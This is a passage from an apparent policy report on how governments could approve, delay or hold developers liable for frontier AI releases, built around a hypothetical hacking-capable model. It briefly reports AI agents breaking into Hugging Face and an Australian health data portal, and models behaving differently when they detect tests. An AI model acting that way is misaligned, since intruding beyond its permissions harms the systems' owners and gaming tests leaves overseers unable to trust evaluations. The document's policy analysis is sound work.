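The main difficulty is deciding what to ban. A summary quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) defines superintelligence as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that could dominate humans, for example by overthrowing the US government. Existing models beat most people at many mental tasks, so a court could read the first part broadly enough to cover them. If the court instead required a system to match people at everything, a developer could escape the ban by pointing to one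 thing its model did badly. The second part is closer to what worries the sponsors, but it is even harder to test.

Heron is good at hacking and probably not a superintelligence, so the permanent ban wouldn't stop it. The temporary suspension of advanced work might.

### What could become law

The bills before Congress will expire if they don't pass before the current session ends in early January 2027. The U.S. House referred the FRONTIER Act to committee on 23 July, and it was still there in September. That month, opponents blocked a separate bill to create an AI Safety Board. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act have published only a discussion draft, which came out on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

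Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects them to press for rules on frontier models, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under a Republican president. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that Trump has objected to anything that might hold the industry back. Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

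| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Who could stop Heron | On what evidence | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Law | Nobody | None would suffice | Fines come after the launch |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Nobody, through an audit alone | None would suffice | An audit wouldn't hold up the launch |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Introduced; revision outlined | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Within days of a warning |
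| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced | Homeland Security | A reported incident | After an incident, with up to 15 days to report it |
| Anthropic's bill | Private draft | A court | Foreseeable, imminent risk of a listed kind | 72 hours to report, then a court case |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Commerce Secretary | Unacceptable danger | Before launch |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced | The new regulator | Too little evidence to approve it | No launch without approval |
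| Third Way's proposal | Think-tank memo | CAISI or a verifier | A failed review | No launch until it passes |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Unveiled; return planned for January | The new department | Heron counts as advanced AI | Work stops until safety rules exist |

### Is approval worth its costs?

The strongest reason to require government approval before a release is that some harm can't be undone. Halting a release afterward won't recover weights that people have already downloaded, or repair a power network already damaged in an attack.

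Medicines are a well-known precedent. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, refused to clear the sedative thalidomide without better evidence that it was safe. In countries that allowed its sale, it caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Under US law at the time, a drug could go on sale unless the agency objected within 60 days, so Kelsey had to keep asking for more information to hold it back. A busier or less stubborn reviewer might have let it through. In 1962, Congress changed the law to require the agency's explicit approval before a drug could be sold.

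Opponents reply that regulators can take too long. Sexton, who supports compulsory vetting, mentions a sunscreen ingredient that Americans got only in 2026, after years of use in Europe and Asia. Developers release new models every few months, so a review that long would be a ban in practice.

Whether a shorter delay is worthwhile depends on how much safer it makes people. If Heron is worth $3bn a year, a 30-day review costs about $250m in lost benefits. The review would be worth that cost if it lowered the chance of a $500bn catastrophe by more than about 1 in 2,000. A reduction that large seems achievable for a model that may be able to attack power companies, but not for one that writes slightly better emails. A law could reduce the cost by setting a deadline and letting defenders use the model during the review.

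Large developers may do best under an approval requirement, because they can sell older models while they wait. A start-up with one model might run out of money. Congress could require approval only for the most dangerous models, but start-ups can build those too, so it would also have to keep reviews short.

The regulator might also come to depend on the companies it oversees. Aircraft need approval before they can carry passengers, but the US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification for the 737 Max. One of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total. Supporters of approval can fairly reply that regulators should have their own experts, though that takes money.

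Politicians could use the power to approve models for their own ends. Sexton notes that officials suspended Fable 5 but took no similar action against GPT-5.5, which he considers about as capable. With an approval power, a president could delay a critic's model by having officials demand another test. Sexton replies that the White House already decides which models reach the market, so a law with clear criteria would make its decisions easier to predict and challenge. The law would only work if it also limited the informal methods the White House uses now, because otherwise a president could use whichever was more convenient.

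Requiring government approval for a release raises a free-speech problem in the United States that most other countries don't have, because American courts are very reluctant to let the government require permission before someone publishes something. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that officials could not require a licence for publishing encryption source code, although the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. An open-weight developer could argue that model weights deserve the same protection. The government could answer that weights are more like a machine than an essay, since nobody reads them. The courts haven't settled this. The free-speech argument is weaker for a model like Heron, because its developer sells a service and doesn't publish the weights.

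If weights do count as speech, the procedure would matter a great deal. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that officials who vetted films had to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and allow prompt court review. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders come fairly close to this standard, because the Secretary must justify them. A licensing law that made the developer prove its model was safe would be much harder to defend.

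Critics can also object that nobody has reliable tests to base an approval on. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that oversight becomes harder as models become more powerful. Government approval might also make customers trust a model more than they should. Sexton concedes that calling a model safe is "an assessment, not a scientific fact".

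But bad tests are also a problem when the developer decides. Requiring government approval means the developer loses some revenue while it gathers evidence, whereas a release without approval leaves people who need electricity bearing the risk of an attack. The lack of good tests is therefore a better argument against a permanent ban or a rigid pass mark than against a short delay.

### How many models can an evaluator review?

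Approval could still fail because there are too few people to do the reviews. Suppose an evaluator works on two models at a time and each review takes 30 days, so it can complete about 24 reviews a year. If developers want to release 40 models that year, the other 16 would have to wait under an approval rule, but would be released unreviewed if the government could only halt releases.

Clearing the queue of 16 models takes eight months, and if another 40 arrive over the following year, the queue will have grown to 32 by the end of it. If Heron had to wait eight months, people would lose $2bn of benefits, and the review would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 250, rather than 1 in 2,000, to be worth the delay. So a rule that makes sense with enough staff may do more harm than good without them.

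The evaluator could cut each review to 18 days and complete all 40, but UK AISI already ran out of time to finish its tests of Astra. The evaluator could instead screen every model briefly and review only the most dangerous ones. But screening works better for abilities that a model shows reliably than for rare successes. If a quick screen consisted of five attempts at the power company test, Heron would have a 59% chance of failing all five.

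Officials also have to decide what counts as a new model. If every update needed a review, officials could have hundreds of releases to review instead of 40, and a developer might have to leave a known jailbreak open while waiting for permission to fix it. The FRONTIER Act would give a Commerce Department official 180 days to write criteria for when a modification is substantial. Those criteria should probably let developers tighten safeguards without asking first.

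Adding staff is the simplest solution, since an evaluator that could handle four reviews at a time would complete about 48 a year. CAISI has a budget of $15m, and Sexton calls for at least $100m. If CAISI spent its whole budget on 40 reviews, that would raise spending per model from $375,000 to at least $2.5m.

Money may not be enough, because few people can do this work and the companies want to hire them too. Since contributing to *Trust but Verify*, one of its authors has moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, another has moved to Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. Private verifiers could pay higher salaries than a government agency, because the developers would fund them. But they would recruit from the same small group of experts, so the number of good reviews might not rise much at first.

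### Liability instead of permission

A government could also leave release decisions to developers and make them pay for the harm they cause. Officials wouldn't have to estimate the danger from Heron in advance, and developers wouldn't have to wait in a queue. The developer, which knows the most about the model, would have a financial reason to run the other nine tests before 1 March. If it launched without them, nobody could stop it, and a court might take years to rule on any damage.

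In an ordinary negligence case, victims have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their loss. Under strict liability, they only have to show that the developer caused the loss. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That describes the Hugging Face intrusion well. It may not cover a criminal who deliberately uses Heron to attack a power company, because the model would be doing what its user intended.

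Victims may also be unable to prove which model an attacker used, particularly if the attacker ran it privately from downloaded weights. Even if they win in court, the developer may not have enough money to pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

Compulsory insurance would help with the last problem. Suppose Heron's developer needs $50bn of cover. An insurer that puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% has to charge at least $50m a year, and one that puts it at 1% has to charge at least $500m. Unlike the developer, an insurer loses money if its estimate is too low. But with no past catastrophes to learn from, insurers might charge far too much or refuse cover. If they all refused to cover a model, companies that voters can't remove would in effect be deciding whether it could launch.

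Under a compromise in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, US nuclear operators must carry private insurance, and they now share the cost of accidents that exceed that coverage, up to a limit. The public is still exposed to losses above that limit, so the industry also needs a safety regulator.

A government can combine liability with approval, but approval can weaken liability. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that federal approval of a medical device blocked many state lawsuits over its safety, because of how Congress had worded the law on devices. If Congress used similar wording for AI and officials approved Heron by mistake, people harmed by Heron might not be able to sue the developer. To preserve their right to sue, Congress would have to state it explicitly in the approval law.

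## Do governments have to agree with one another?

Whether governments need to agree depends on which model people are worried about and where its developer is. An American law could stop a laboratory from launching Heron, the invented model that sometimes broke into a copy of a power company's network. But it couldn't stop a developer in another country from publishing the weights of an equally capable model, which Americans could download the same day.

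### What one government can do alone

A government has the most power over developers on its own territory. It can send in inspectors, restrict a model's internal use and stop a launch everywhere. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all American, so the United States could regulate most closed frontier models without other governments' agreement. Its export controls of June 2026 cut off users worldwide from two Anthropic models.

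Governments can also set conditions for foreign developers that want to sell to their citizens, as the EU does. This works well when the people at risk are the model's users. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, keeping it off the market protects most of the people it would have harmed.

A national ban works less well when the danger is that users will harm other people. If Britain banned Heron and other countries didn't, British power companies couldn't use it to look for flaws in their own networks, but a criminal abroad could still use it to attack them. A developer may also decide that a small market isn't worth the trouble, so a threat of exclusion from the EU would put more pressure on developers than one from New Zealand.

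National rules are weakest against open-weight models from abroad. A government could ban local companies from running such a model, and hospitals and banks would obey, but criminals wouldn't. The government also can't fine a developer that has no staff, offices or customers in the country.

### How much time a delay buys

The best open-weight models seem to trail the best closed ones by roughly four months. This working figure is based on estimates that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published in May 2026 and that UK AISI published for cyber tasks in July.

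Suppose Heron is ready on 1 March and the government blocks it for good. If open-weight models lag four months behind, one that can do much the same appears around 1 July, so the block delays wide access to Heron's abilities by four months rather than preventing it. If a rival launches a similar closed model on 15 April, the public waits only about six weeks, though that model would at least come with safeguards. The delay lasts longer only if other developers hold back too, including those that publish weights.

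The real lag could be longer, because open-weight models may do better on published tests than in real work, and because some developers train on the outputs of closed models and would not have Heron's. But it could also be shorter, since a single skill, such as finding software flaws, may spread faster than the average suggests. Theft of Heron's weights could eliminate the lag.

Four months can still be useful if defenders have the model in the meantime. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said in October that two government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, according to NDTV Profit. A team handling 60 a week would need about 17 weeks, or just under four months, to deal with 1,000.

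But a fix helps only where someone installs it. If a fix is ready after two months, and a water company updates its systems every six months, the company has a one in three chance of installing it before July. Defending against biological threats is harder. In four months, companies that sell synthetic DNA could tighten their checks on customers, but nobody is likely to develop a new vaccine and give it to a whole population.

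The lag is therefore a better argument for staged release than for a simple block. If officials keep Heron from everyone during a 30-day review, the open-weight model still arrives around 1 July, and power companies and software makers have three months to prepare their defences instead of four. Giving them Heron on 1 March, while the review goes on, preserves the full four months.

### The dispute over British testing

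Events in September 2026 showed how much Britain's testing depends on another government. On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 to a few approved partners. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, UK AISI had not received the model beforehand, the first time it had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the US had access to the model. He also said the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

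On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes a senior official as saying "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners got the models. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

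The White House's concern was reasonable, because a new model may reveal flaws in American systems and can leak from any organisation that holds it. But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software, and under this policy they would have to wait for help protecting it. The official's claim about "every new frontier model" is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's early access to Astra, unless American officials had already finished with that model.

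Anthropic appears to have complied with the request, but it is unclear when the White House made it, so the company may have had its own reasons for withholding Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said in its launch announcement, cited by the Greek news site Enikos, that it was coordinating with the US government to give more partners access, at home and abroad, as soon as possible. This suggests that officials had some say in who got the model. After the export controls in June, Anthropic also had good reason not to annoy them.

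At the United Nations, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, promoted Britain as an "honest broker" on AI and called for a single set of global principles and standards. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

Less than three weeks later, the US dropped the request. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models for UK testing* cites an 11 October Telegraph report that American developers could again give Britain early access to their models. The next day, Narayan confirmed that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that anyone "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

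Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access to anything besides Mythos 5.1, so the practical damage may have been small. But British officials had no right to the models in September and could only lobby to get them back.

A government without its own frontier developers can still set rules for its own market, make companies pay for harm, test models already on sale, and make its hospitals and power networks harder to attack. But it can't decide when a model launches elsewhere, and it can get access to an unreleased model only if the developer agrees and the developer's government doesn't object. Britain is better placed than most such countries because Google DeepMind is based in London, although its parent company is American.

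Britain could make early testing a condition of sale, which would give developers a stronger reason to cooperate. But if the US government forbade a company to hand over its model, Britain would have to waive the condition or do without the model.

Also, only one government can insist on reviewing a model first. If Washington and London each took 30 days, their reviews would use up half of the four-month lead if done one after the other, or a quarter if done at the same time.

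### Shared evidence, tests and limits

Governments can share evidence about the dangers, run the same tests, or accept the same limits on what developers may release. So far they have made good progress on sharing evidence, some on shared tests and very little on shared limits.

In November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the US and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit. They recognised that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, but left each country to make its own policy. At the same summit, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before release.

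The main product of governments' cooperation on evidence is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts prepared under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. About 30 countries and international organisations, including China, backed it. The US had backed the first edition but declined to back this one, according to TIME. Its topics include how easily users can remove safeguards from open-weight models, and the growing tendency of models to behave differently when they detect a test. The report doesn't recommend policies.

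Governments work together on testing through a network of AI safety institutes, which nine countries and the EU launched in San Francisco in November 2024. The US, Britain, Japan and Singapore belong to it, but China doesn't. In its joint exercises, several institutes test the same model and compare results. The first used Meta's Llama 3.1, and later ones covered models' performance in different languages and as agents. A small change in the instructions or tools that testers give a model can change its score. If the British and Japanese institutes got different results for Heron, they would need to know whether they had tested it in the same way.

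The institutes can agree on a model's score without agreeing on what score would make it too dangerous. Governments have not agreed on a threshold, and at the 2024 Seoul summit they left companies to set their own. The EU's 27 members share a binding law, which shows that governments can make joint rules, but that law sets no common threshold.

The later summits moved away from the subject. China signed the main declaration in Paris in February 2025, but the US and Britain refused. A year later in New Delhi, more than 80 countries, including the US and China, endorsed a declaration mostly about spreading AI's benefits, which was easier to sign because it was not binding.

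### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The US has most of the leading closed models and China has many of the best open-weight ones, so an agreement between them would matter more than any other. During Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the two countries agreed to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They held the first talks in September as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

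At that meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he kept chip export controls out of the talks. Days later, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced plans to set up an incident channel and hold another round of talks in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

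The November round was supposed to deal with releases more directly. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Gilad Abiri argued in an opinion piece for the Chinese outlet Caixin that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Even an exchange of testing methods would be useful, because the network of institutes does not include China.

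After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is the closest the two countries have come to a shared limit on AI. But the agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It also covers only the military use of AI, not the release of models by developers.

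Trump's position is unclear. At the summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but he then told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. He may mean that each country should write its own rules and share information with the other, which would make the two statements consistent, but he hasn't said what the rules would be.

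United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the next round of the AI dialogue would take place on 27 November, but it isn't clear that it did. In December the South China Morning Post said the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down Frontier AI Development*. Trump and Xi have another chance to discuss both at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

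The channel also needs rules. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wants the two sides to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report.

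Getting governments to tell one another about AI incidents would be hard. In June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data portal and gained access to files. Australian officials disclosed this only in late September, as CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reports. Perhaps the United States should have to tell China about an incident like that, since the next victim could be Chinese. But American officials might not want to reveal what their companies' agents can do, and a channel between those two countries would not help Australia.

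### Would a few countries be enough?

Governments can regulate frontier AI without one another's consent, and worldwide agreement may never come. In the three years after the Bletchley summit, governments did not agree on any limit on frontier releases, but the EU and several American states passed their own laws. Those laws also give diplomats something concrete to compare. The lack of international agreement is therefore a poor reason for a government to have no incident reporting or testing at home.

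The more serious objection is that a country helps its rivals when it restrains its own developers. Bessent says the US "must stay ahead" and that its laboratories are the best defence against Chinese models, which he blames for AI-based attacks. Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, also opposes a general slowdown and says "development is paramount".

Bessent's account leaves out Hugging Face and the Australian portal, where the agents were OpenAI's. But he has a point about long pauses. If American laboratories stopped for a year and open-weight developers kept up their pace, the open-weight models would catch up after about four months and lead for the other eight. Open-weight developers might well slow down without closed models to learn from, but relying on that would be a large gamble for a government.

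If every American model waited 30 days for a review before release while its developer carried on with research, the public lead over open-weight models would shrink from four months to three and stay there. The fear of falling behind is therefore a much better argument against a long pause by one country than against a short review before release.

Amodei and others want wider cooperation, but it needn't include every country, because only a few have developers near the frontier. Suppose the US and China both required tests before the release of the most dangerous models, including open-weight ones, and blocked any that failed. The time defenders had to prepare would then depend on how far behind the best developer in any other country was. If that developer were a year behind, defenders would have 12 months to prepare for Heron's abilities instead of four.

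Partial agreements have worked before. In 1963 the US, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. France and China stayed out, and tested there until 1974 and 1980 respectively, but the treaty still ended most such tests. It helped that a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere is hard to hide. An agreement on AI would probably be harder to verify, because a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one training a harmless model.

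A rule about publishing weights would be easier to check than a rule about training, because nobody can publish weights in secret. Catching a violation wouldn't undo the release, but it would let other governments respond, and a government that expected a response might make its developers follow the rule.

China would probably have to give up more under such a rule, because so many of its leading developers publish their model weights. It would want something in return, most obviously access to chips. The United States kept chips out of the September talks and tightened China's access to them again in the week of the Shenzhen summit.

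## What does the public want, and how can it take part?

The public can take part in decisions about acceptable risk through polls, deliberation and elections. Polls can show what worries people, though they often ask about questions people have only just started thinking about. In deliberation, a group of ordinary people hears evidence, argues about it and reaches a judgment, which can help choose a limit on risk. Voters also elect legislators, who can set a limit or tell a regulator to set one, and only a law can make developers keep to it.

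### What polls show

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of US adults said so, while 27% called the pace "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63% in February, before Anthropic announced Mythos and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The pollsters offered slightly different answer choices, but opinion seems to have barely changed. It probably reflects general unease more than a judgment about particular models.

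Few people want to stop AI altogether. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most of the 2,051 US adults surveyed on 16–18 September wanted to slow AI down but also thought the US had to develop it faster than China.

Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) came closest to asking who should decide on a release. The polling company questioned 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June, while export controls were keeping two Anthropic models off the market. When the government and AI companies disagree about safety, 49% thought the government should generally have the final say, 15% chose the companies and 35% weren't sure. Democrats (53%) and Republicans (52%) were almost equally likely to choose the government. But when asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine if "the model" was safe, 56% of people said they didn't know enough about the situation.

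In the same survey, 81% supported letting the federal government block the release of an AI system "if it is found to pose a risk". The published results show no "not sure" answer, which may have inflated support. A bigger problem is that every frontier model poses some risk, and the question doesn't specify how large the risk must be or who has to find it. Most of the disagreement between developers and governments is about those two points.

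The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June for its *AI Toplines* (2026). It found that 65% wanted mandatory government review of companies' most advanced models before release, while 22% preferred voluntary review. But the question left out whether officials could stop a model that failed, so some of the 65% may not want licensing.

Many people want companies and the government to share responsibility for regulating AI. In Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), 54% of 1,002 registered voters polled in May wanted the tech industry to have a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI, and 51% wanted the same of the federal government. None of these polls asked who should set the acceptable level of risk for a release, or offered the public as an answer. But in Verasight's *How Americans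 want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), 78.4% of 1,000 adults said in May that they had little or no say in how companies and the government develop and regulate AI.

The wording of a poll question can greatly change support for a policy, so a campaigner could accurately quote very different figures for the same proposal. When AIPI asked voters to choose between pairs of policies, 63% preferred a temporary ban on building more powerful AI to no regulation, but only 21% preferred the ban to compulsory guardrails.

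An Australian survey asked how much risk from AI people would accept. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that 94% of 933 respondents expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which he estimates carries a 1 in 30 million risk of death per flight. He also found that 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would refuse even a 1% risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

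These answers would be hard to turn into a limit. A 0.5% risk is 1 in 200, and no airline could operate with that risk on each flight. A risk per flight also isn't comparable with a single risk to everyone. People can sincerely want AI to be as safe as flying and also want the benefits of taking more risk, and survey respondents have little time to work out which matters more to them.

Opinion on who should regulate AI also varies by region. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, people in Southeast Asia have the most trust in their own governments to regulate it, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical.

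### What American voters decided in November

In an exit poll at the 3 November 2026 midterms, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. The question combined the two subjects, so the result doesn't separate anger about electricity bills from fear of an AI-designed virus. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters thought AI did more harm than good, and that large majorities opposed a data centre in their own community.

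The AI-related ballot measures that made news that day concerned data centres, not the release of models. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 local measures in ten states, and voters favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them. Many applied only to large projects, typically those drawing more than 25 megawatts. More than half of the measures began with citizens rather than officials, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). This is good evidence that people will use power over AI when the law gives it to them. But it is little help in predicting how they would use power over releases, because a data centre's neighbours worry about water, noise and electricity prices, and a new model doesn't raise those concerns.

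Lau and colleagues write that voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate" on AI, but that it is unclear what lawmakers will do with it. Some winning candidates had asked for much more than limits on data centres. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, called for a pause in AI development. But people choose a candidate for many reasons, and about four in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on AI. The new Congress will have the authority to limit releases if it can pass one of the pending bills, but it can't determine from the election results where to set those limits.

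### Experiments in deliberation

AI companies have paid for several experiments in public participation. In June 2023, OpenAI worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to find out which AI risks Americans cared about most. They recruited 1,000 people who roughly matched the US population. Participants used an online tool called All Our Ideas to compare pairs of statements and choose which mattered more. They could also add statements for others to judge. The tool ranked the statements by estimating how often each would be chosen over another picked at random.

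Participants ranked good governance highly, and many worried about relying on systems that people don't understand. A ranking like this could help a developer decide what to test before a release. But it can't measure how much of any risk people would accept, because someone who worries more about cyberattacks than job losses might tolerate a lot of both or very little of either. The participants also didn't discuss the risks with each other, so the exercise was closer to a poll than to a citizens' assembly. OpenAI didn't announce any release rule based on the ranking.

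Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran a more ambitious project that year, called Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles for their answers. About 1,000 Americans used the online platform Polis to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals, contributing 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. Polis groups people who vote alike, and the researchers kept the statements that had wide support across the groups.

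The public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's by about half, but put more weight on impartiality and on making the chatbot accessible to people with disabilities. The researchers trained one small model on each constitution. Both did about equally well on language and maths tests, and people found them equally helpful and harmless, but the public's model showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes. Anthropic later added a principle on accessibility to the constitution of Claude 3, so the exercise changed a commercial model. However, the exercise covered only how a model should behave and left Anthropic to decide when to release one.

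More recent projects have also mostly been about how models should behave. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers from its models, compared their preferences with its own rules for model behaviour, and changed some of the rules. Later that year, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a non-binding deliberative poll on AI agents for a group of companies that included Cohere and Meta. In a deliberative poll, organisers ask a representative sample of people the same questions before and after they read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issue in small groups and question experts. About 500 people in the US and India took part. They were more comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks than high-stakes ones, and wanted users to keep control.

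Governments have sometimes given such groups more influence. In March 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry texted randomly chosen people to invite them to discuss online scams and deception, including AI-made fakes, and 447 took part. They supported requiring platforms to check who was behind an advertisement, and a law passed that July included this requirement. But the discussion was about the misuse of AI on social media. There seems to be no public record of an assembly in 2025 or 2026 that tried to set a limit on the risk from releasing frontier models.

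The closest precedent is South Korea's 2017 decision on whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6. A committee surveyed about 20,000 people and selected 500 of them to study the question, of whom 471 took part to the end. They had about a month to read and watch material from both sides, then met for three days. In the first survey, about 36% of respondents were undecided. At the end, 59.5% of the participants wanted to finish the reactors and 40.5% wanted to scrap them. President Moon Jae-in had promised in his campaign to stop the project, but his government accepted the result and construction resumed.

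### How a citizens' panel could advise on a risk limit

A similar panel could advise on a general limit for how much risk a country should accept from frontier models, and a regulator would apply the limit to each model. The panel should not advise on individual launches, because it would need months, whereas OpenAI launched Astra four weeks after first announcing that the model might be at the Critical level.

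Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on which treatments to pay for. For years, its Citizens Council of 30 members of the public discussed general questions of value and left decisions about individual drugs to expert committees.

Organisers could select a panel by sending 20,000 invitations to random addresses, then drawing 100 people from those who accept, so that the panel matches the country in age, sex, region and education. They should also match it on attitudes to AI, since enthusiasts and people who fear AI are more likely to volunteer. A larger panel is more likely to reflect the majority view. If 60% of the public would favour a certain limit after hearing the evidence, a random panel of 100 has a 97% chance of producing a majority for it, compared with 67% for a panel of 12. Paying members and covering childcare would help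 people with little spare time or money to take part.

The panel should hear evidence from developers, their critics, people who run hospitals and power networks, and experts who disagree about the size of the risk. It should also be able to call its own witnesses.

**The question.** "Is AI safe?" would be useless, because nobody could turn the answer into a rule. The panel could instead consider all frontier models together and decide what yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people the country should tolerate. Few people have a feel for such small numbers, so the organisers should also show what each limit means over a longer period:

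| Chance per year | Chance over 50 years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 200 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in a million | About 1 in 20,000 |

Members would need to know the drawbacks of a stricter limit, such as later access to a model that finds flaws in hospital software. They should also say whether to allow a model's release when the risk estimate is too uncertain to show whether the risk is above or below the limit.

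The regulator should have to reply in public within a fixed time, perhaps 90 days, accepting or rejecting each of the panel's recommendations with reasons. When most of NICE's council wanted to give special weight to saving people in immediate danger of death, NICE declined to adopt such a rule and explained why. A government can also promise too much. In France, President Macron said he would pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", then dropped or weakened many of them. In 2021, the members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. Once the regulator has replied, the legislature could put the limit into law, and a new panel could review it every two or three years.

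### Could such a panel do the job?

Most people can't judge whether a test of hacking ability is any good, and the Verasight poll suggests that many of them know this. But experts would estimate the risk, and the panel would decide only how much of it to accept. Most of the South Koreans who started out undecided about the reactors reached a view. The panel would still have to understand that an estimate could be wrong by a factor of 40, as in the earlier example where nobody knew how many groups were planning attacks. Members might also choose a different limit depending on how the organisers expressed it. To check for this, the organisers could give half the panel yearly figures first and the other half 50-year figures. If the two halves chose very different limits, the regulator shouldn't put much trust in either.

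Some of the evidence would be secret, but the panel doesn't need to know how an exploit works to say how many deaths it would tolerate and how often. Officials would mainly need the secret evidence later, to check a model against that limit. A security official could still frighten the panel by hinting at threats he can't describe. A judge with security clearance could check that any summary of classified evidence was fair, and the panel could ignore claims the judge hadn't checked.

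Stopping the organisers from steering the result is harder, because they write the question and choose most of the witnesses. In Anthropic's experiment, the researchers supplied the first statements and turned the winning ones into principles. They may have done this fairly, but a panel on risk limits run by a developer would convince few people. In Verasight's June survey, 43% thought AI companies designed their proposals for regulation mainly to benefit themselves, and 9% thought they designed them mainly to protect the public. A government that wants its AI industry to grow isn't neutral either.

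An independent body could run the panel, let developers and their critics both vet the material, and publish all of it. It could also pay for two panels with different organisers. If both panels chose about the same limit, the result would be much harder to dismiss. Limits as far apart as 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 would probably mean that the organisers had influenced the result.

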